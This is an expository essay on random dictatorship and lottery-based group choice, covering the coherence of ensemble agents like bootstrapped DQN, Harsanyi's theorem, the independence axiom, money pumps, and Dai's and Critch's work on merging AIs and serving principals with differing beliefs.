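In economics, a Pareto condition requires a group's decision to respect any preference that all its members share. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) applies this condition to choice probabilities. If every person chooses x from a menu more often than y, the planner who chooses for the group must also choose x more often. If everyone is at least twice as likely to choose x as y, the planner must be too. More generally, the planner's choice probabilities must satisfy every linear inequality that each person's probabilities satisfy.

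They assume that each person, and the planner, has a random expected utility, and that exact ties have zero probability for the people. They then prove that the planner satisfies the condition if and only if

planner's distribution of utilities = Σ wᵢ × person i's distribution of utilities

with fixed weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The planner therefore chooses as if drawing person i with probability wᵢ and letting that person choose, which Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey themselves describe as random dictatorship.

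One set of weights works for every menu, which is surprising because the condition concerns one menu at a time and so seems to let a planner favour one person on some questions and another person elsewhere. If no single set of weights worked, some linear inequality would hold for every person's distribution and fail for the planner's. The proof constructs a menu that turns this inequality, to a close approximation, into a statement about choice probabilities, and the planner would violate the condition on that menu.

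Their example has two equally weighted groups choosing between a and b. In one group, 90% of people prefer a, and in the other, 30% do. The lottery chooses a with probability 0.6. If every preference has strength 1, a planner who maximises total utility always chooses a. This breaks the condition, because both groups choose b at least 10% of the time. If the second group's preferences are three times as strong, the planner switches to b, but the lottery still chooses a with probability 0.6 because nobody's choices have changed.

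The condition also excludes compromises. If nobody ever picks the middle option from a menu, the planner must not pick it either, even if everyone would prefer it to the lottery. This is a strong reason to doubt the condition, because a random dictatorship can lose a lot of welfare by ignoring such options.

The condition is also a poor guide when members' choices vary because of mistakes rather than tastes. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey prove that, on any menu, a planner who satisfies the condition matches an outside chooser no more often than the best-matching person does, and no less often than the worst. Suppose three heads each choose the correct one of two doors 80% of the time, with independent errors. Any lottery over them is also right 80% of the time. A majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, which is more often than any single head, so it violates the condition.

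## Is a system ruled by such a lottery one coherent agent?

An observer can ask whether a system acts coherently, as a single agent with settled aims would, even without being able to tell from its choices alone whether it contains several members. The answer depends on the test of coherence, and decision theorists and philosophers use at least four.

### Four tests of coherence

- One utility function explains the choices, so the system acts like an expected-utility maximiser.
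- The system keeps its plans. What it intended before the draw is what it does afterwards. Decision theorists call this dynamic consistency.
- Nobody can exploit the system with a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free.
- The members accept the arrangement, because each expects to do at least as well with it as without it.

The table applies the tests to the corridor, where member L always walks to the left exit and member R to the right one.

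| Test | One episode, after the draw | The lottery, before the draw | A long run of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One utility function | Passes, with the drawn member's | Passes only if the system is indifferent between L and R | The same, unless the utility function covers whole histories |
| Kept plans | Passes | Passes if nothing reopens the draw | Passes if no dictator can change later draws |
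| No exploitation | Passes if the drawn member would alone | Passes if the system refuses a second draw | Passes if nothing of value survives the reset |
| Acceptance | The loser objects | Passes if each member's alternative is worse | The same, and a loser has later draws to look forward to |

The system is easiest to see as one coherent agent within a single episode. If it draws L, then L's Q-values explain all ten steps and L completes the walk it began, while R's Q-values have no influence.

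Before the draw, each member expects 1/2 by its own table. L would do better if it ran every episode, so whether it should accept the lottery depends on the alternative. If the agent would otherwise stay in cell 0, both members gain from any draw that gives each of them some chance of being selected.

Over many episodes, the problem comes from anything that persists after a reset. Suppose the system holds a ticket for one of the exits, worth 1.5 per episode to L if it is for the left exit and to R if it is for the right. A trader will swap the ticket for a fee of 1, which both members count as a loss. Each new dictator that inherits the wrong ticket pays for a swap, because the 1.5 it gains exceeds the fee. With equal weights, this happens in about half the episodes, so the trader collects about 50 over 100 episodes. Each member gains about 75 from the ticket and loses about 50 in fees, for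 a net gain of about 25. If the system had drawn one dictator at the start and kept that dictator's ticket throughout, each member would have expected 75. Looking ahead doesn't help the members, because the next dictator is as likely to want a swap whichever ticket it inherits.

There is no such trade in an Atari game because the reset restores the starting position, but a person or company that changed its guiding policy every day would often face one.

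### The argument against, and the reply from indifference

The case against calling the system one agent has three premises:

1. A coherent agent maximises the expected value of one utility function.
2. Such an agent never strictly prefers a lottery to every one of its outcomes.
3. The system insists on a lottery between its members, even though it could simply follow one of them.

If all three are true, the system is not a coherent agent. The second premise follows from the averaging inequality. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends the first, arguing that anyone who violates an axiom of expected utility theory would, in some possible situation, knowingly end up paying for something they could have kept for free. (For one of the axioms, continuity, Gustafsson finds only something close to such an argument.)

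The simplest reply is to deny the third premise. An agent that is indifferent between the exits can choose one by tossing a coin, and its choices then look the same as the lottery's. A theorem about Pareto optimal policies makes this reply quite general. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy improves one member's expected utility without reducing another's. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves that every such policy maximises some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. In the ten-step corridor with equal weights, going left, going right and tossing a coin all score 1/2, so an agent that maximises that sum may toss the coin.

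But the maximiser is indifferent only when the two exits score exactly the same. If the reward at the left exit rises by 1%, the maximiser goes left every time, since left now scores 0.505. Under the lottery, the agent still goes left in half the episodes, because neither member's favourite has changed. Indifference also doesn't explain the odds. If seven of ten heads favour the left exit, the system goes left in 70% of episodes, whereas an indifferent agent would have no reason to choose 70% over 10%. Critch similarly acknowledges that maximising a weighted sum doesn't determine which policy to choose when several tie for the highest sum.

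No drawn member would choose a coin toss over its own favourite exit, so the lottery comes entirely from the code that runs the draw. While the system is still learning, its designer has a good reason to write that code, because exploration is valuable, and an expected-utility maximiser could randomise for the same reason. The argument against the system being one coherent agent is therefore strongest once learning is over.

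### An objective that calls for a lottery

Another defence accepts that the system prefers the lottery and rejects the first premise instead. It starts with an objective that Thompson sampling maximises exactly. Let wᵢ be member i's weight and pᵢ the probability that the system does what member i likes best, and suppose for simplicity that no two members have the same favourite. The objective is to maximise

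w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + … + wₙ log pₙ

where the probabilities must add up to 1. Moving a tiny amount of probability to member i raises the total at a rate of wᵢ/pᵢ. At the maximum, no such move can help, so this ratio must be the same for every member. Since the weights and the probabilities both add up to 1, the ratio is 1, and therefore

pᵢ = wᵢ

This point is a maximum because the logarithm is concave. The result is Thompson sampling if the weights are posterior probabilities, and random dictatorship if they are voting weights.

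With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, a draw with matching probabilities scores −0.61, an even draw scores −0.69, and a 90/10 draw scores −0.76. Giving either member all the probability scores minus infinity, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as a probability approaches zero. An agent with this objective therefore strictly prefers the lottery to following any one member.

Because of the logarithm, maximising the objective is the same as maximising a weighted geometric average of the probabilities, which is the product of each probability raised to the power of its member's weight. The result is also a weighted form of the Nash bargaining solution, for members who care only about being in charge and get nothing if they fail to agree. Without the logarithm, the objective would be the weighted arithmetic average, and the best choice would be to give all the probability to the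 member with the largest weight.

Most members, however, would care about results. Suppose the left exit is worth 10 to one member and 0 to the other, the right exit is the reverse, and a compromise is worth 6 to both. If the product uses expected utilities instead of the chances of being in charge, a fair draw scores 5 × 5 = 25 and the compromise scores 36. The objective leads to a lottery here only if it counts first choices alone. An advantage of doing so is that a probability of zero means the same for everyone, while a product of utilities depends on where each member's scale has its zero.

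The objective also doesn't determine how long a member should stay in charge. It leads to one draw per episode if the options are whole policies, and a new draw at every step if they are single actions.

### Alice and Bob's move

An agent that ranks L and R equally but strictly prefers a coin toss between them violates the independence axiom. Under that axiom, mixing R into both options at even odds should leave them equally ranked. Mixing R into L gives the coin toss, and mixing R into R just gives R, so the agent should rank the toss equal to R.

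Some defenders of the lottery conclude that the axiom demands too much, and they illustrate this with a married couple. Alice would rather live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. He would like living there far more than in either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. The numbers below are one way to fill in the example.

| Place | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Product |
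|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

Suppose the couple choose whatever gives the highest product of their expected utilities. If California were impossible, they would move to Boston. Since the California offer is likely, they need a fallback in case it doesn't come. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 and Bob expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, so the product is 18.04. With Boston as the fallback, they expect 2 and 8.8, and the product is 17.6, so they choose Atlanta as the fallback.

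The two plans differ only in the fallback, so independence requires the couple to rank them as they rank the two cities. The couple reverses that ranking to be fair. The 80% chance of California already gives Bob most of what he could hope for, so Alice gets her way in the remaining 20% of cases. If the offer never comes, Bob ends up with neither California nor Boston, and has to count the chance he had as part of his share.

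### One kidney and one treat

Economists have debated this kind of case since the 1960s. In 1955, John Harsanyi proved that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities if every person and society as a whole satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society respects any preference that everyone shares. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that such a sum gives society no reason to hold a fair lottery. In Uzi Segal's version, two patients need one kidney, and each gets a utility of 1 with it and 0 without it. Giving it to either patient produces a sum of 1. A coin toss gives each patient an expected utility of 1/2, which also adds up to 1, but most people would say that the toss is fairer.

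Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, trace the disagreement to how the options are described. If the description lists only who gets the good, the coin toss always leads to an outcome that the planner ranks no higher than the others. If it lists each patient's chances, the toss is the only option that gives both patients a 50% chance. They suggest that a 50% chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good itself. If the good were worth 1 to each patient and a 50% chance of it were worth 0.6, the toss would total 1.2, and even a planner who added up welfare would choose it.

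The conflict with independence also arises with divisible goods. In *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, Fudenberg and Levine (2010) describe someone who would rather keep 8 and give another person 5 than have 7 each. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether this choice takes effect, and if it doesn't, the chooser gets 1,000 and the other person gets nothing. The chooser might then prefer 7 each, to compensate the other person for the risk of getting nothing. Fudenberg and Levine prove that no preferences satisfying independence can show this pattern, even if the axiom applies only to fair coin tosses.

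A second result in the same paper counts against rules like Alice and Bob's. A rule that depends only on each person's expected utility can't reflect whether people share the same fate. A coin flip that gives a prize to both people or to neither gives each of them the same expected utility as a coin flip that decides which one gets a prize. Someone who thinks it better for people to share the same fate cares about ex post fairness, which the product of expected utilities leaves out.

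Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, prove a variant of Harsanyi's result whose axioms are compatible with a concern for ex ante fairness. In their variant, welfare is a quadratic function of individual utilities. The product of two expected utilities is a function of this general kind. In the kidney case, the product is 0 if either patient is certain to be treated and 1/4 if the toss decides.

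*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes a mother with one treat and two children. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but she prefers to toss a coin. Her daughter wins. Her son points out that she preferred a toss to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses, because he has had his chance.

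If she agreed to another toss, she would have the same reason to toss again after every result. A mother willing to pay a cent for each fair toss would lose a dollar in 100 tosses, and the children's chances would still be even. By refusing, she treats the toss her son lost as relevant to what she should do now.

Per-episode sampling also keeps the result of its one draw, while per-step redrawing is like a mother who tosses again whenever a child asks.

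### Can Alice and Bob be exploited?

Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish three ways of choosing when earlier plans and later preferences conflict, and each leads to a different result for Alice and Bob.

A myopic couple does whatever looks best at the moment. If the offer doesn't come, they compare the two cities again, find that Boston beats Atlanta by 8 to 3, and drop their plan. An exploiter could charge them a small fee to switch their fallback from Boston to Atlanta before the news, and another to switch it back afterwards.

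A sophisticated couple predicts this change of mind and would pay beforehand to commit to Atlanta, because they know they would otherwise choose Boston. A fee that lowered each partner's utility by 0.02 would be worth paying, since 2.18 × 8.18 = 17.83 is still more than 17.6. But they could have gone to Atlanta for free, so paying leaves both partners worse off and meets Gustafsson's definition of a money pump, even though they foresaw the change of mind.

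A resolute couple moves to Atlanta because that was the plan, and pays nobody.

Gustafsson argues that resoluteness is no defence. If the couple still prefer Boston when the time comes, going to Atlanta means acting against their own preference. If adopting the plan changed their preference, then they had to give up their original preferences to escape exploitation, which suggests that something was wrong with those preferences. If the plan made it impossible to choose Boston, then the couple had the option of binding themselves, which was not part of the original problem and might have required them to give something up.

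Much of this depends on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what is rational at any point depends only on what can still happen from there. Machina's mother openly violates it. For someone who thinks Bob's lost chance of California was a real benefit to him, the principle assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. Bradley and Stefánsson report that most decision theorists take rationality to require the sophisticated approach, but argue that a concern for how chances are distributed can sometimes justify departing from the principle.

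A program like bootstrapped DQN is able to commit to the drawn head, because it stores the head's number and its code has no step that could reconsider the choice before the episode ends. It commits without giving anything up, so nobody can charge it for the commitment. This protects the system from exploitation within an episode, but it doesn't fully answer Gustafsson, who objects to the preference for the lottery rather than to the system's behaviour.

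### Four objections

**The outcomes are described too coarsely.** Perhaps "the daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" and "the daughter gets the treat because her mother chose her" are different outcomes, and "Atlanta after a good chance of California" might likewise differ from "Atlanta when California was never possible". The mother and the couple would then satisfy independence, because they were never comparing the same outcomes. This is natural enough for the mother, since people care about fair procedures. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to describe outcomes this way or give up the independence axiom.

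Any choices can be made to fit some utility function if outcomes are described in enough detail, so the first test of coherence would exclude nothing. Gustafsson avoids this by limiting what it is rational to care about, and rules out caring about a plan merely because one adopted it. Redescribing outcomes this way also fits an ensemble badly, because the utility function would have to distinguish "the left exit, reached by a head drawn at random" from "the left exit", and no head's Q-values do.

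Harsanyi's theorem shows that a group that respects unanimous preferences and satisfies the axioms of expected utility must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Alice and Bob reject one of those axioms, independence, so the theorem doesn't require them to maximise a weighted sum. One consequence of rejecting independence is that they are willing to pay for a commitment.

**Bob could compensate Alice.** Suppose the offer has fallen through and the partners can transfer utility one for one. If they move to Boston and Bob gives Alice 2, she has 4 and he has 2, whereas in Atlanta they would have 3 and 1. Keeping to the plan therefore leaves both worse off. This objection succeeds wherever such transfers are possible. The usual reply is that it is hard to compensate someone for a large decision, such as where to spend one's life. The members of an ensemble normally have nothing to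 transfer to each other.

One objection is that a rule for making decisions is not a preference. On this view, a couple has procedures for settling disagreements, but only Alice and Bob have preferences. Those who attribute preferences to the couple respond that Bob has conflicting motives of his own, so a strict enough standard would leave him without preferences too. The objection is hard to resist for an ensemble, since no member ever chooses a lottery when it could have its favourite. But it also undermines the argument that the system is incoherent, because the independence axiom is a condition on preferences, and a procedure for taking turns can't violate it any more than a country's electoral law can. If the lottery is only a procedure, the system is several agents, or one agent per episode, rather than a single incoherent one.

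### Two AIs that need the same resources

Agents that want to cooperate can trade or merge. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares these options for two AIs and for two companies. Trading requires bargaining and enforcing contracts, and the two sides miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, and it might be easier for AIs than for companies because two AIs could create a third to act for both.

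Two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) described a case where this fails. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same utility function, but for staples. At most one can succeed, and both can fail by fighting a destructive war or taking half the universe each.

Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI consider merging into one that maximises the sum of their utilities, and that the merged AI could achieve the paperclip goal with probability 0.95 or the staple goal with probability 0.94. It would always make paperclips. The staple AI can predict this, so it would refuse to merge unless the new AI gave both goals a reasonable chance. But no expected-utility maximiser would strictly prefer such a mixture to the better of the two goals. Dai concludes that two rational AIs might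 be willing to merge only into one that is irrational by the standard theory.

One reply is to toss the coin before building the new AI. Both AIs hand their resources to a mechanism they trust, which tosses a fair coin and then builds an AI with only the winner's goal. The new AI is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Before the toss, the paperclip AI's expected utility is 0.475 and the staple AI's is 0.47.

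The coin doesn't have to be fair. If each AI would have a 30% chance of success in a war, both gain from any coin that gives paperclips a probability between about 32% and 68%. Dai thought each AI would insist on nearly 50%, but what each should accept depends on how well it would do without a deal.

The coin toss lets the two AIs merge, but it doesn't make the pair a single maximiser. The AI they build can pass the first three tests, but before the toss the pair still jointly prefers a lottery to either certain outcome. The losing AI would back out after the toss if it could, so the handover has to be irreversible before the coin lands. The arrangement resembles per-episode sampling with a single episode that never ends. If the merged AI drew a new goal every year, it might never bring either total to 60%.

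### When members hold different beliefs

Dai's other example concerns two AIs that disagree about facts. They find a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best alternative use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try its combination, because the expected value is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a probability of 0.45, for an expected value of 1.35, so it would try neither. Both AIs would therefore refuse to merge.

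Critch studied how one machine should act for people with different beliefs and utilities. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. They can agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. The table compares this bet with simpler rules, using each person's own beliefs.

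| Rule | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Draw one person to decide | 15 | 15 |
| Divide the cake equally | 20 | 20 |
| Give it all to whoever predicted the colour | 27 | 27 |

Random dictatorship comes last. Critch proves that no robot which keeps fixed weights on the two people's expected utilities can match the bet for both of them. To be Pareto optimal, the robot has to change the weights as it observes the world. After t observations, person i's weight is proportional to

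wᵢ × Pᵢ(o₁, …, oₜ)

where wᵢ is the starting weight and Pᵢ is the probability that person i gave to those observations, given the actions the robot took. If everyone has the same beliefs, these probabilities are equal, the weights never change, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

Posterior sampling updates its hypotheses by the same formula, but in Critch's result a person's weight also determines how far the robot's actions serve that person's wishes. This makes no difference if the members of an ensemble all want the same rewards and differ only in their beliefs. But it matters if L and R stand for people who want different things, and L is certain that the left exit gives a reward. If the agent finds that exit empty, this one wrong prediction reduces L's weight to zero, and R's wishes decide everything from then on.

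Such a robot seems to change its goals over time, so it fails the first test when judged from moment to moment. As a whole, though, its policy maximises expected utility in an imaginary problem where a hidden coin toss at the start decides whether the world works as Alice believes and her utility counts, or as Bob believes and his does. Critch calls this hidden variable "merely a fiction". The robot passes the second test too, because it follows one plan from beginning to end, and Alice and Bob both accept that plan in advance.

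An actual lottery plays a smaller part in the theory. Critch assumes that the robot can draw between policies before it observes anything and then follow the chosen one, a "once and for all" decision. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a later version of the work, makes the same assumption. Unlike redrawing at every step, this assumption ensures that any average of two achievable pairs of expected utilities is also achievable, which the proof requires.

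The theorem is a limited guide to fairness. It assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A policy that serves only Alice counts as Pareto optimal, so the starting weights must be set some other way, such as by bargaining. Critch notes that people may have an incentive to misreport their beliefs or exaggerate what they have at stake, a problem that random dictatorship avoids.

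The bet also looks worse ex post. Alice and Bob each expect 27, but one of them will get nothing, and their expectations can't both be accurate. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that ex ante and ex post judgments of social welfare can be combined when everyone faces known probabilities, but not when people must rely on their own beliefs. They say essentially the same limitation stops Harsanyi's theorems from extending to such cases.

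### A dictator that can rig the next draw

In Critch's result, evidence shifts the weights. A dictator might also shift them on purpose, a problem that arises in the sortition model of moral uncertainty. In that model, a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct draws one at random, perhaps every morning, in proportion to their credence in it, and follows it until the next draw. The model involves no bargaining, whereas Newberry and Ord's imaginary delegates negotiate before they vote.

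Suppose a person has 60% credence in one theory and 40% in another, and plans to draw one to follow each day for 100 days. If the second theory is drawn on the first day, the person can expect to follow it on about 40 of the remaining 99. By that theory's standards, the best use of the day might be to sign contracts, give away money or change the weights so that the person has to follow it on all 99. The same would be true of the first theory if it were drawn. The original plan to draw every day with the same weights would then fail the test of kept plans on the first day.

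If every theory can entrench itself equally well, entrenchment doesn't change any theory's initial chance of control. But the first draw decides everything, so 100 lotteries become one. The effect is worse if only some theories permit rigging the draw, because control would eventually pass to one of those. Suppose a theory with only 5% credence permits rigging and the others forbid it. With one draw a day, that theory has a 95% chance of winning at least once in 60 days, and one win is enough for it to rig every later draw.

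Even without rigging, daily draws make a person hard to cooperate with. A promise made under Monday's theory may carry no weight under Tuesday's, and the person may keep paying to undo what they did the day before, as L and R did with their tickets. Longer terms reduce these problems, but they also give each dictator more time to entrench itself.

A dictator is a threat of this kind only if it cares about what happens after its term and its actions can affect the draw. Moral theories usually meet both conditions, since they apply to the whole future and the person who acts on them also runs the lottery. A head in bootstrapped DQN meets neither, because its Q-values count only rewards within the episode and its actions in an Atari game don't change the random numbers that select the next head.
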